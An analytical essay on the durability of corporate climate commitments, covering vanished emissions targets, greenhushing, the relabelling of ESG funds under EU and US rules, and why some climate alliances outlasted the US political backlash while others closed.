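The TPI Centre at the London School of Economics scores large banks on their climate plans. In its 2025 review, 95% of scores were the same as a year earlier and the banks whose scores had changed scored lower, according to e-mc2.gr's *No major banks have yet committed to stop funding new oil, gas*. Some banks had replaced "commitment" or "target" with "ambition" or "aspiration". TPI Centre's *State of the Banking Transition 2026* (2026) found that the 36 banks it assessed had become less ambitious overall in three years and that some had cancelled commitments.

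The centre also found that none of the banks assessed over those three years had set a new 2030 target in 2026, though I wouldn't read much into this.

A bank that set its targets in 2022 doesn't need new ones, and few banks would set a target in 2026 that is due in 2030.

### Targets that expired before the backlash

Companies were already letting climate targets disappear before the political backlash. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020, using data from CDP, an organisation that collects companies' climate disclosures. It included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered more than 80% of a company's direct emissions or of its emissions from purchased electricity.

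| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Reported missing it | 88 | 8.5% |
| Stopped reporting on it before the outcome was due | 320 | 30.7% |

A company whose target disappeared did not necessarily stop cutting emissions. Finnair's financial statements for 2020 did not mention its 2020 target, but the airline had set two new ones, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Jiang and colleagues think some of the 320 companies silently removed a target they expected to miss and others moved on to a more ambitious one. As a group, the 320 cut emissions about as much as the companies that achieved their targets.

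Still, among the companies with vanished targets for total emissions, 63% would have missed them, based on their own disclosed figures. If the same share applied to all 320 companies with vanished targets, about 200 more would have missed their targets, and the overall failure rate would be about 28% instead of 9%.

The researchers may also have undercounted disappearances. They counted a company as "disappeared" only if it had no other 2020 target with a reported outcome, and they left out companies that had stopped reporting to CDP altogether. The pandemic explains few of the cases, since only 15% of the disappeared companies stopped reporting on their targets in 2020.

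The American campaign against ESG came too late to explain these disappearances. So when a company's climate target disappears in 2026, the backlash is only one possible cause. The company may also have wanted to avoid reporting a failure.

### What a missed or vanished target costs

Jiang and colleagues found no press coverage of any of the 320 climate targets that vanished. Of the 88 companies that reported missing a target, only three received coverage for it, and all three had admitted the failure in their own sustainability reports. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies, and only 26 acknowledged the miss.

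Investors did not react noticeably either. The researchers looked at share prices and trading in the three days around the release of CDP data, sustainability reports and news articles, and found no significant abnormal returns. Two large agencies did not significantly lower the environmental ratings of companies that missed their targets, compared with companies that met them, except that one agency gave lower scores to companies that missed unambitious targets. Shareholders did not submit significantly more environmental proposals to companies that missed their targets.

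By contrast, media sentiment and environmental ratings improved after companies announced their 2020 targets. A company could therefore gain from making a promise and lose almost nothing by letting it lapse. This may help explain why companies that set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records.

Kraft Heinz and FedEx are possible exceptions. News headlines mentioned their missed targets, and over the following days Kraft Heinz's shares did about 6% worse than expected and FedEx's about 4% worse. Both companies received environmental shareholder proposals the next year. Two cases can't establish a pattern, and other news may have moved the shares. But if publicity is what makes missing a target harmful, the companies that admit it are the most likely to be harmed. Targets also disappeared more often in countries that required environmental disclosure, perhaps because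 openly missing a target would have done companies more harm there.

### Greenhushing

Greenhushing means keeping a climate policy but no longer talking about it. A company might do this to avoid lawsuits over exaggerated claims or attention from hostile officials. Frances Sawyer of the consultancy Pleiades Strategy told the Sierra Club that people in finance were using coded language to keep their climate conversations more private.

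Researchers can look for greenhushing by asking executives what their companies do and what they say publicly, or by comparing successive company reports. Jones concludes from the Conference Board's polls of sustainability executives that companies have seldom abandoned climate work altogether, but that many now choose more carefully what to disclose. Some executives expected to publish less even if the work continued.

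Such polls can make quiet withdrawal look like greenhushing. The respondents run the programmes, so they have reasons to say the programmes continue, and a company that has closed its programme may have nobody left to answer. Suppose 100 companies stop mentioning a climate policy. Sixty still follow it and 40 have abandoned it, including 30 that have also eliminated the sustainability job. If everyone who remains answers honestly, 60 of 70 respondents, or 86%, will report that the policy continues, although only 60% of the companies still follow it.

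Comparing documents can produce the opposite mistake, because it would make all 100 companies look as if they had given up. Citi's report, for example, doesn't mention its 2030 sector targets. The bank may be preparing a separate update, avoiding political attention, or losing interest in the targets, and we can't tell which from the report alone. The same ambiguity will arise when AI companies stop mentioning a safety commitment.

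Greenhushing probably makes a policy less durable, even when the company still follows it. If customers and campaigners no longer know that the policy exists, the company can drop it later without embarrassment.

### Why the totals look better than the oil industry

The number of companies with climate targets has barely changed. Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* found that 64% of 1,957 large listed companies had net-zero targets in November 2026. Among American companies, the share had slipped from 52% to 51% in a year, despite growing political hostility. Jones found that 84% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, disclosed some climate target in 2025.

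Yet among the world's 50 largest listed companies, Net Zero Tracker found that more were weakening or dropping their climate targets than strengthening them. Most of the negative changes had come since 2024, particularly at financial institutions and oil and gas companies.

Both findings can be true. If ten oil companies dropped their net-zero targets, the share of all 1,957 companies with a target would fall by only half a percentage point, although those ten might affect the climate more than hundreds of retailers and software firms. The share also wouldn't change if a company kept its 2050 target but weakened its milestones, applied the target to fewer of its emissions, or started calling it an aspiration. Only 11% of companies with net-zero targets met all seven of Net Zero Tracker's minimum criteria for a credible target.

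Even before the backlash, oil companies may also have had more reason to stay silent than to admit failure. In Jiang and colleagues' sample, only two energy companies reported missing their 2020 targets, but about 39% of energy companies had targets that disappeared, the highest share of any sector.

Emissions are a better, though imperfect, guide to companies' conduct than the number of targets. Among S&P 500 companies with a target for direct emissions, 58% reported flat or rising direct emissions between 2021 and 2025. Jones cautions that this does not prove they will miss their targets, since some cuts may come late. The pandemic may also have held emissions down in 2021, which would make later years look worse. But only 24% of the executives were confident about most of their company's goals.

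Executives seem to worry more about cost than about politics. When asked what was likely to make their company adjust or delay a target, 55% chose capital, cost or return on investment, and 45% chose changing regulatory or disclosure requirements. Growth in AI adds to the cost pressure because data centres compete for the same money and clean power. Google's electricity demand rose 37% in 2025, and Amazon's emissions from purchased electricity rose 34%.

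### Exits, pledges and lending

It is hard to tell from a bank's own figures whether its climate pledge affects its lending, because lending to coal or oil may fall for other reasons. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Marques-Ibanez and Verner, 2024) compares banks that had made climate commitments with banks that had not, using official records of bank lending in 19 European countries. If both groups cut lending to a polluting sector by 10%, for example, the commitments probably made no difference.

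In the 2024 version of the study, banks with climate commitments reduced credit to the sectors they had targeted, but their lending and loan pricing changed no differently from other banks'. Making a commitment did raise a bank's ESG rating. The largest banks and those already lending most to polluting industries were especially likely to make one.

Another version of *Business as Usual* reports even less effect. Net-zero banks did not reduce the supply of credit to targeted sectors or lend more to renewable energy projects. Their borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets or reduce their verified emissions, so the banks do not appear to have persuaded their customers to change either. The estimates were precise enough to rule out even moderate effects. However, they apply to lending in Europe, and American banks also help oil companies sell bonds and shares.

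The annual campaign report *Banking on Climate Chaos* counts both kinds of financing. According to RRI, an environmental group that endorsed the 2026 edition, the world's 65 largest banks provided $906 billion to fossil fuel companies in 2025, about 8% more than in 2024. Financing for companies building new wells, pipelines, terminals and coal plants rose 27%. American and Japanese banks led the increases, while 26 of the 65 reduced their financing.

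The 2025 total can't show whether the exits led banks to lend more, because it has no comparison group. It covers the first full year after the American banks left, but demand for energy was also growing, and these banks might have lent more even as members. A fair test would compare banks that left with similar banks that stayed, before and after the departures. The alliance closed in October 2025, so even the banks that stayed were members for only part of that year.

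Goldman's record shows why leaving the alliance is a poor sign that a bank's conduct has changed. ShareAction reports that Goldman's fossil fuel loans rose from $18.9 billion in 2023 to $28.5 billion in 2024. Goldman belonged to the alliance until December 2024, so its exit did not cause the increase.

A company that keeps its climate goal isn't necessarily reducing its support for fossil fuels. Citi still has its 2050 goal, but it increased its fossil fuel financing in 2025 and rose from seventh place in the ranking of banks that arrange such deals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Deals Have Net-Zero Activists Axing Playbook* (2026). Trellis found that Citi commits more than twice as much each year to fossil fuels as to low-carbon energy. This doesn't necessarily break the bank's promise, because it has 24 years left to change course.

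## What happened to ESG fund labels?

European fund managers gave up many ESG labels mainly because regulators tightened the definitions. Hundreds of funds moved to a weaker legal category in late 2022 and early 2023, and more than a thousand changed their names in 2024 and 2025. Many of these funds kept much the same investments, while other funds sold fossil fuel shares to keep their names. In the United States, where state officials attacked ESG itself, the causes are harder to separate.

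### How a disclosure rule became a label

The EU's Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR) took effect in March 2021. It requires firms to disclose how their investment products take account of ESG risks and the harm the investments may do. The required disclosures depend on which article of the regulation a fund falls under. Article 8 covers funds that "promote environmental or social characteristics", and the stricter Article 9 covers those with a "sustainable investment objective", according to Sustainable Investor's *Significant Article 9 Downgrade in Q4 2022*. All other funds fall under Article 6.

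The articles set disclosure requirements, and managers decided for themselves which one fitted each fund. But investors wanted a quick way to tell which funds were green, so the industry began to call Article 8 funds "light green" and Article 9 funds "dark green". *Green finance reform* (2026), by Renew Europe, the liberal group in the European Parliament, says the regulation was meant to provide transparency but the market used it as a sustainability label.

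Managers had good reason to want the greener category. In the second quarter of 2022, investors withdrew €30.3 billion from Article 8 funds but put €5.9 billion into Article 9 funds, according to Morningstar's *713 Funds Alter SFDR Status in Just Three Months*. That quarter, managers upgraded 696 funds and downgraded 16. Most upgrades were from Article 6 to Article 8. Some managers had added binding ESG criteria or changed a fund's whole strategy, so the upgrades were not all relabelling.

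The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, found that funds also attracted more money when they added ESG words to their names. Inflows were 9% higher, or 16% higher if the words were environmental, according to an ESMA webinar (ESMA, 2026). Between 2019 and mid-2024, the share of the EU's standard retail funds with ESG words in their names rose from 5% to 15% (ESMA, 2025).

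### The downgrades of 2022 and 2023

ESMA then clarified that an Article 9 fund should hold only sustainable investments, apart from things like cash and hedges. A fund with 70% of its assets in sustainable investments could no longer stay in the category. Even managers who thought all their holdings qualified risked a regulator later disagreeing, because the law defined "sustainable investment" loosely.

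Managers moved 307 funds from Article 9 to Article 8 in the last months of 2022. These funds held €175 billion, or 40% of the Article 9 category, according to Morningstar's *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds Q4 2022* (2023). Funds with another €99 billion followed in January 2023.

Downgrading a fund from Article 9 to Article 8 did not require it to sell anything, but new money going into the fund then counted toward Article 8, which made Article 9 look less popular. In the first quarter of 2023, Article 9 funds took in €4 billion, their lowest quarterly inflow up to then, while Article 8 funds took in €25.4 billion. Morningstar's *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds Q1 2023* (2023) attributed the Article 9 slump largely to the reclassifications.

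Real withdrawals came later, in the last quarter of 2023, when investors took a record €26.7 billion out of Article 8 funds and Article 9 funds had their first net withdrawals, according to Morningstar's *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds Q4 2023*. Yet the two categories' combined share of EU fund assets rose to almost 60%. Morningstar's *Article 8 Funds Suffered Their Highest Quarterly Outflows in Q4 2023* attributes the rise to managers still moving funds up from Article 6 and to higher share and bond prices. The labels now covered so much of the market that they did little to help investors choose between funds.

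### ESMA's rules for fund names

ESMA published guidelines on fund names in May 2024. They applied to new funds from 21 November 2024, and existing funds had until 21 May 2025 to comply or change their names. A fund with an ESG-related term in its name must use at least 80% of its investments to pursue the environmental or social aims it has declared. The other conditions depend on which terms the name includes.

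| Words in the name | Companies the fund must exclude | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Social or governance terms | Makers of controversial weapons, tobacco producers, and companies that violate international standards of conduct | None |
| "Transition" | The same | Investments are on a clear and measurable path to change |
| Environmental terms, including "ESG" | The same, plus many fossil fuel companies | None |
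| "Impact" | The same, plus many fossil fuel companies | Investments aim at a measurable benefit |
| "Sustainable" | The same, plus many fossil fuel companies | A "meaningful" share of sustainable investments |

The fossil fuel exclusions come from the EU's rules for Paris-aligned benchmarks, which are indexes designed to fit the Paris Agreement. They rule out companies that get at least 1% of their revenue from coal, 10% from oil, 50% from gas or 50% from carbon-intensive electricity. ESMA later said that "meaningful" should mean at least 50%, but Morningstar noted that Sweden requires 80% and Denmark 85%. A fund called "sustainable" may therefore meet the standard in one EU country but not in another.

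### How many funds changed their names or holdings

Morningstar estimated that at least 1,450 funds had changed their names since January 2024, about 31% of those the guidelines covered. This is the best estimate of how common renaming was, but it doesn't show how many of the other 69% changed their holdings and how many did nothing.

ESMA studied notices that the 25 largest EU fund managers sent to their investors about 924 funds, and found that 64% of the funds changed their names. Of these, 61% dropped all ESG terms and 21% chose a term with easier conditions, such as "ESG" instead of "Sustainable", according to ESG Today's *Two-thirds of ESG Funds Change Names*. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA TRV Risk Analysis* (2025) reports that half of the funds that dropped ESG terms adopted alternative wording.

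ESMA's 64% is about twice Morningstar's 31% because ESMA's sample leaves out most of the funds that changed nothing. Their managers had no reason to send a notice.

In the same sample, 56% of funds updated their investment policies, mostly to exclude fossil fuel companies. Since 64% changed their names, at least a fifth did both. A new policy doesn't always change a portfolio much, because a fund might write down an exclusion it already practised. *Esma ESG rules prompt fund name changes* (Mitra, 2025) describes a Morningstar review of 132 funds in which many dropped ESG terms but most kept their strategies.

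Sustainalytics' *ESMA Fund Naming Guidelines* says the exclusions led funds to sell holdings, mainly in fossil fuel companies. According to Agence Europe's *Guidelines on fund names have helped reduce greenwashing, ESMA concludes in report*, ESMA concluded that less ambitious funds tended to drop their ESG terms, while the more committed ones made their portfolios greener faster than all other funds did. But ESMA was assessing its own rules, and managers chose whether to keep their funds' names. A manager that was already planning to sell its oil shares could easily have kept the word "sustainable", so the guidelines may explain only part of the change.

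### The United States

In both 2023 and 2024, American investors took more money out of sustainable funds than they put in. Managers closed some of these funds and removed ESG terms from the names of others.

U.S. state officials made the ESG label a liability in a way that European regulators had not. In Europe, a fund with "ESG" in its name has to exclude most oil companies. In Texas, a 2021 law against doing state business with companies that divest from fossil fuels gives fund managers a reason not to advertise that they exclude oil companies. For a large manager that sells funds in both places, wording that satisfies one set of officials may offend the other.

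The federal rule on fund names, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) expanded in September 2023, has so far survived. Katten's *SEC Extends Compliance Dates for the Names Rule Amendments* explains that a fund whose name suggests a particular focus must adopt a policy of investing at least 80% of its assets in line with that focus. Unlike ESMA's guidelines, the rule doesn't list companies that an ESG fund must exclude, so a fund can call itself ESG and own oil companies if they fit its stated criteria.

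The SEC has delayed the rule once, by six months in March 2025. It also let existing funds comply on rolling dates tied to their financial years, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Defers Names Rule Compliance Date, Permits Rolling Compliance for Existing Funds* (2025). In February 2026 it postponed a related reporting form but did not change the rule's dates (SEC, 2026). Those dates were 11 June 2026 for fund groups with at least $1 billion in assets and 11 December 2026 for smaller ones.

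The rule may still change, because the SEC is reviewing the 2023 amendments. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, sees the review as part of a wider retreat in which the SEC stopped defending its climate disclosure rules and, in 2024, disbanded its Climate and ESG Task Force. The names rule may have lasted better than those initiatives because it also covers words such as "growth" and "value", which makes it harder to attack as a climate policy. The head of the fund industry's trade group complained in 2023 that the rule covered more than three-quarters of American funds, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Updates FAQ on Controversial Fund Names Rule* (2026).

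### The EU's new categories

The EU is replacing Articles 8 and 9 with categories designed to be labels. The European Commission proposed them in November 2025, and Parliament and member states reached a provisional deal on 19 November 2026. Anadolu Ajansı's *AB, finansal ürünlerde sürdürülebilirlik kurallarını sadeleştirecek* (2026) describes three categories.

- Sustainable funds contribute to sustainability goals.
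- Transition funds invest in companies or projects that are not yet sustainable but have a credible plan to become so.
- ESG basics funds take account of ESG criteria without meeting the conditions for the other two.

A fund must invest at least 70% of its portfolio in line with its category's strategy and exclude harmful industries and activities. Only funds that belong to a category may make ESG claims in their names and marketing. The 70% threshold is lower than ESMA's 80%, but it will be law, while ESMA's is only guidance. Renew Europe says the deal also cuts client documentation to two pages and ends managers' firm-wide reporting on a set of harm indicators.

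The transition category has been the most disputed. In September, before the final deal, Eurosif (2026), an association for sustainable finance, criticised a draft that could admit companies with plans to expand fossil fuel production. Such a company could qualify if it spent at least 20% of its capital budget on activities that the EU classifies as green, planned to cut its emissions and met some further safeguards. Eurosif wanted funds to judge the company's whole strategy. The final deal keeps the 20% minimum but requires the share to grow, and the company must have a dated plan for cutting emissions that is consistent with the Paris Agreement. This partly meets Eurosif's objection, although up to 80% of the company's investment could still go to other activities. However, excluding every oil company would prevent transition funds from financing the firms with the most emissions to cut.

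Eurosif also opposed letting funds for professional investors opt out. The final deal makes the category rules voluntary for alternative investment funds, such as private equity and hedge funds, that are sold only to professionals.

The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to approve the deal formally. The new rules will apply two years after publication, so Articles 8 and 9 will remain in use until at least the end of 2028.

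### Politics, returns and legal risk

Worry about claiming more than they could prove would explain why European managers downgraded funds to Article 8 and why some funds changed "Sustainable" to "ESG" in their names. The American campaign against ESG was growing when the downgrades happened, so it is also a possible cause. But a manager who wanted to escape that campaign would have had little reason to choose Article 8, which the market still treated as an ESG label, or to adopt the word "ESG", which American politicians were attacking.

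Weak returns are also a poor explanation for the downgrades. Investors were still adding money to Article 9 funds in late 2022, and Morningstar's *ESG Fund Downgrade Accelerates* attributed the downgrades to regulatory changes and uncertainty about the definition of a sustainable investment.

Returns and economic conditions better explain the withdrawals of 2023. Interest rates had risen, and funds that avoided oil companies had missed the profits that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But Article 6 funds were still attracting money in the third quarter of that year, so a general withdrawal from investment funds cannot fully explain the outflows. Some investors may have lost confidence in ESG, or Article 6 funds may have held more of the assets that were in demand.

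The European reform also looks less like a response to political attack than the end of the climate alliances does. Gerben-Jan Gerbrandy, who led the Parliament's work on it, said groups from the Greens to the right-wing ECR supported it. He has an interest in praising the deal, but a coalition that broad would be unusual for a measure meant to punish green finance.

In the United States, all these pressures encouraged managers to drop ESG terms from fund names. Doing so could reduce the risk of a complaint from Texas and of an accusation of greenwashing, and could help sell a fund with disappointing returns. A count of renamed American funds therefore can't show how many managers gave in to political pressure.

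### Why a smaller label can be a better one

Suppose 100 funds call themselves sustainable, and 60 of them meet a reasonable standard. A regulator then requires every fund that uses the word to meet that standard. Of the 40 funds that fall short, 30 drop the word and 10 change their holdings to keep it. Five of the 60 funds that already meet the standard also drop the word, because their lawyers are worried.

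| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Funds using the label | 100 | 65 |
| Labelled funds that meet the standard | 60% | 100% |
| All funds that meet the standard | 60 | 70 |

A newspaper could correctly report that a third of sustainable funds had dropped the label, even though more funds now meet the standard than before. Conversely, if the 10 funds had also dropped the label and kept their holdings, the label would still have become more accurate, but no fund would have changed what it owned.

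The result depends partly on who writes the definition. Under the original SFDR, fund managers largely decided what "sustainable" meant and whether their funds qualified, and they stood to gain from being lenient on both. AI companies are in a similar position when they set the thresholds in their own safety frameworks and judge whether a model has reached them.

It also matters whether anyone can check the claim. An outsider can compare a fund's holdings with a list of excluded companies, but can't easily check whether a manager "considers" climate risk. This may be why the fossil fuel exclusions led to actual sales, while Sastry and colleagues found little or no effect from banks' much looser net-zero pledges.

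Once a claim has legal consequences, a company can make the claim true, weaken it, or find words that the rule doesn't cover, and fund managers did all three. New wording is the hardest response to regulate because each new word may need a new rule. The EU's latest deal tries to avoid that problem by reserving ESG claims for funds in the three categories, so regulators will have to decide which of the new words amount to an ESG claim.

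## Which kinds of commitment survived the backlash?

Promises tended to survive when American officials had little power over the firms that made them, or when customers wanted the firms to keep them. The wording seems to have mattered less. Two alliances had very similar texts, but one survived and the other did not, and a scheme that asked banks only to assess and manage the risks of large projects still lost four of its biggest American members. Promises that firms made individually mostly outlasted joint ones, though this may be partly because different kinds of firm made each type.

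### Why asset owners stayed when banks left

The Net-Zero Asset Owner Alliance resembles the banking alliance that closed in October 2025. UNEP FI runs it with the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), the investor network that Vanguard agreed to leave when it settled with the states. Its members are institutions such as pension funds and insurers, which invest directly or through asset managers. They promise to bring their portfolios to net zero by 2050, in line with limiting warming to 1.5°C, and to set interim targets every five years. Like the banks, they expect governments to do their part.

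The Net-Zero Asset Owner Alliance had 88 members with $9.5 trillion in 2024, according to its *Latest News and Press Releases*. By April 2026 it had 86 members with $9.2 trillion, according to its *UN Pension Fund and Caisse des Dépôts CIOs elected as Co-Chairs* (2026). The banking alliance went from more than 140 members to none in the same period. The current version of the asset owners' *Governance Document* (2026), from November 2025, still contains the core of their promise, the 2050 date and the 1.5°C limit.

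Since the texts are so alike, the members more likely explain the difference. A large bank wants to lend to Texan companies and handle the state's bond sales, so Texas can punish it by taking that business away. A European pension fund gets its money from its own members, and no American state can withdraw it. Pension funds also compete with one another much less than banks or insurers do, so their joint target is harder to describe as a conspiracy among competitors. The asset owners may also have been more committed from the start, because their alliance began in 2019 with only 12 members, two years before the rush to sign pledges in Glasgow.

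The insurers in the alliance are more exposed. Munich Re, one of the largest, withdrew from the Asset Owner Alliance and three other investor groups in June 2025, citing legal uncertainty about how different countries would treat private initiatives and the complexity of climate reporting (Munich Re 2025). According to ESG Today's *Munich Re Exits Major Net Zero Coalitions*, the company kept its ambition of net zero by 2050 and said it had met or exceeded its 2025 targets, including a 29% cut in the emissions of its investment portfolio. Munich Re is therefore very unlikely to have left because cutting emissions was too difficult.

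The net-zero alliance of export credit agencies is also still growing. These agencies are public or publicly backed bodies that lend money or provide insurance to help their countries' companies sell abroad. In November 2026 the alliance reported that members' net-zero committed portfolios had grown by 58% to $376 billion, according to Sustainability Online's *Net-zero committed portfolios up by 58%, NZECA report finds* (2026). The increase may come from new members or from old members committing more of their existing business, so it doesn't show how much their conduct changed. Still, a joint climate promise could grow in 2026 when its members answered to their own governments rather than to American state treasurers. An agency would lose that protection if its own government turned against climate policy.

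### Joint and individual promises

Munich Re's history is also good evidence that firms find joint promises harder to keep than individual ones. When it left the insurers' alliance in 2023, its chief executive, Joachim Wenning, said insurers worldwide could do very little together without material antitrust risk, according to Insurance Insider US's *Munich Re withdraws from Net-Zero Insurance Alliance citing ‘antitrust risks’*. Two years later the company gave much the same reason for leaving the investor groups and argued that it could pursue its targets better alone.

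Under the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), each company sets its own emissions target, and SBTi checks whether the target is ambitious enough to meet a common standard based on climate science. Companies don't have to agree on anything with their competitors. The number of companies with validated targets rose from about 4,200 in 2023 to 7,200 in early 2025 and passed 10,000 in January 2026, according to ESG Today's *SBTi Passes 10,000 Companies with Validated Science-Based Climate Targets*. More than 2,800 of them received validation in 2025, the year the banking alliance shut down and the asset managers' initiative suspended itself.

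Companies can also publicly commit to set a target later. ESG Dive reported that 21% of the 12,353 companies listed by SBTi had made only this weaker commitment at the end of 2025, down from 40% in 2023. Some companies that had made this commitment presumably went on to set targets, but the share would also fall if companies let their commitments lapse.

SBTi's growth doesn't prove that individual promises would have saved the banks' pledges. SBTi is open to manufacturers, retailers and many other companies that Republican officials have mostly left alone. The officials singled out banks and fund managers because those firms decide who gets money. Wells Fargo's 2050 goal was also an individual promise, and the bank dropped it two months after leaving the alliance.

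### Outcomes, procedures and open guidance

A firm can promise an outcome, such as halving its emissions, or a procedure, such as considering climate risk before it invests. Procedures are usually cheaper to follow, and officials have less to object to because a firm that follows one can still finance whatever it likes.

The PRI mainly commits its signatories to procedures. They accept six principles on using ESG information in their investing and reporting on what they do. According to Danesmead Advisory, the minimum requirements are a responsible investment policy that covers half of a firm's assets, someone to carry it out, and oversight by senior staff. A fund that owns mostly oil companies could meet all of these requirements.

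PRI seems to have survived the backlash well. According to PRI, more than 4,000 investors reported in 2025, the most ever. Signatories completed 98% of the mandatory submissions, and PRI expelled nobody that year for failing to meet the minimum requirements (PRI, 2025). But it had also made reporting easier by letting nearly all signatories file partial reports. In 2026 it stopped publishing the section in which firms describe their size and the assets they hold (Daskam Smith and Riedl, 2026, *The 2026 PRI Reporting Window Closes 29 July*). Outsiders can therefore learn less about each signatory.

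The Equator Principles, which banks created in 2003, are also mostly procedural. They tell a bank how to identify, assess and manage the potential harm from a dam, mine or pipeline before financing it. In March 2024 JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo disappeared from the list of signatories. *JPMorgan, Citi, Wells, BoA are no longer signatories to the Equator Principles* (Jessop, Binnie and Kerber, 2024) reports that all four said the principles would continue to inform their work. Barclays, HSBC, Deutsche Bank, Royal Bank of Canada and other global banks remained signatories at that point, according to Sierra Club's *Big 4 US Banks Abandon Standards to Protect Environment and Communities* (2024).

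Political pressure on the four banks was growing, but their exits also followed changes to the group's governance and its rules for signatories, according to Devex's *Major US banks leave global environmental and social standards group*. Either the pressure or the changes could have been the main cause, but the banks left the Equator Principles even though the commitment was modest and procedural.

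JPMorgan later dropped its restrictions on coal and Arctic drilling, a decision that ShareAction's *Director Voting Research Note JPMorgan Chase* (2026) criticised. The Equator Principles had not required those restrictions, so JPMorgan might well have dropped them even if it had remained a signatory.

When a bank says that principles still "inform" it, the principles have become close to open guidance, which anyone may use and nobody signs. The banking alliance also ended as guidance. Guidance can survive almost any backlash because it has no members to lose, and it can preserve technical knowledge for banks that still want to set targets. But nobody has committed to following it, so a guidance document that remains online is no evidence that banks do.

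### Checks and penalties

SBTi checks a company's target before the company can advertise it as science-based. Historically, it mainly checked how ambitious the target was, and a company with a validated target could still miss it. Version 2.0 of SBTi's net-zero standard, released on 11 June 2026, also covers how companies carry out their targets, report on them and assess their progress, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard 2.0*.

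The new standard also gives companies more ways to meet their targets and recognises that they may run into obstacles. Slaughter and May's *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard version 2.0 published* emphasises its stronger accountability and transparency, and NewClimate Institute's *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (2026) discusses its stronger requirements for transparency and integrity. SBTi therefore appears to have asked companies to disclose more while giving them more room in how they cut emissions. This trade may help a standard survive because it makes honest compliance easier without making failure easier to hide.

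The Asset Owner Alliance lets members have their targets and progress verified by the alliance or by a third party. A member must meet the minimum criteria or publish a reasonable explanation of why it can't. If it does neither, the alliance's staff privately notify it and offer help for six months. The steering group may remove it only after that. The member can resign at any stage, in which case the alliance simply takes its name off the website. A non-disclosure agreement covers the discussions.

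These rules make departures hard to interpret. A member might have left because it feared a lawsuit, lost interest, or was about to be expelled for doing nothing, but outsiders would see only that its name was gone. PRI has been more open about failure at least once. According to Investment Week's *PRI cuts asset managers from signatory list*, it removed four asset managers after reviewing its signatories, the first it had expelled for failing its standards.

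It also matters who checks a company's compliance. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter from more than 40 campaign groups, asks standards bodies to use auditors independent of the companies they assess, and to restrict those auditors from selling the companies other services. It also asks that auditors hear from workers and affected communities rather than rely on information the company supplies. An alliance that reviews its own members' targets would struggle to meet these criteria, because it has an interest in reporting that its members are succeeding.

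Stricter checks make a commitment more meaningful but may also drive members away sooner. S&P Global reported that insurers left just before their first targets were due, which let them avoid both publishing a target and visibly missing the deadline. The banking alliance was more lenient. After American banks threatened to leave in 2022, it clarified that it would impose no additional requirements, according to GTR's *Six big US banks pull out of Net Zero Banking Alliance*. The banks still left about two years later.

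### Customers, contracts and regulators

Members could resign from any of these groups without a penalty from the group itself. Any penalty for leaving had to come from someone else, such as a customer or a regulator.

In Brunel Pension Partnership's *Asset Owner Statement on Net Zero Asset Managers (NZAM)*, asset owners with $3.7 trillion supported the continued participation of existing signatories and encouraged other fund managers to join. Large managers compete for these owners as clients, which gave them a reason to listen, although a manager might ignore the statement if it doubted that the owners would ever move their money. Many of the large managers returned when the initiative reopened with softer commitments.

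State Street offers an unusually clean comparison because it answered to both sides. It pulled its American business out of the asset managers' initiative but kept its European and British businesses in, according to ESG Today's *State Street Pulls Out of Net Zero Investor Group in U.S*. These businesses had the same parent and were subject to the same text, so neither the company's general attitude to climate change nor the commitment's wording can explain the split.

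Older safety schemes suggest that voluntary cooperation can do more when other institutions support it. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) used regulatory documents, incident statistics and case histories to study aviation and nuclear power. They concluded that industry consortia had been key to improving safety in both, and directed some recommendations to national regulators as well as to the consortia. Airlines and nuclear operators answer to strict regulators. They also have a selfish reason to care about their competitors' safety, because one crash or meltdown can frighten customers and politicians away from the whole industry.

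Climate alliances lacked this advantage, since a bank doesn't lose customers when another bank finances a coal mine. But we can learn little about political backlash from aviation and nuclear power, because few politicians campaign against aircraft safety.

### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | Form of promise | What members promise | Who checks | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset Owner Alliance | Joint | Outcome: net zero by 2050 | The alliance or a third party | Kept its 2050 goal and nearly all its members; made its target rules more flexible |
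| SBTi | Individual, under a common standard | Outcome: emissions targets | SBTi checks the targets | Passed 10,000 companies in January 2026; adopted a more flexible standard in June |
| PRI | Joint principles, individual policies | Procedure: a policy, oversight and reports | PRI reviews the reports | Had a record number of reports in 2025; made less of them public in 2026 |
| Equator Principles | Joint | Procedure: assess and manage project risks | Mostly the banks | Lost four large American banks by March 2024; other global banks stayed |
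| Asset managers' initiative | Joint | Outcome at first, now mainly procedure | Mostly the managers | Relaunched in February 2026 without the 2050 requirement |
| Banking alliance | Joint | Outcome: net zero by 2050 | Mostly the banks | Closed in October 2025; only guidance remains |

No single feature separates the schemes that held together from those that didn't. The Asset Owner Alliance and the banking alliance both made joint promises of an outcome, but they were at opposite extremes of durability. Promises of procedure did fairly well, though the Equator Principles lost important members and the asset managers' initiative survived partly by dropping what had made it demanding. The table covers only six cases, and their members differ greatly, so it can suggest what to look for but can't measure the effect of any feature.

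### When a firm keeps its promise

These cases fit a simple condition. A firm keeps a promise as long as

K + P < B

- K is the direct cost of keeping it, including staff time and lost business.
- P is the expected cost of political punishment, which is the chance that officials act against the firm multiplied by what their action would cost it.
- B is the expected cost of breaking the promise, which is the chance that anyone important notices multiplied by the resulting loss of customers, reputation or legal standing.

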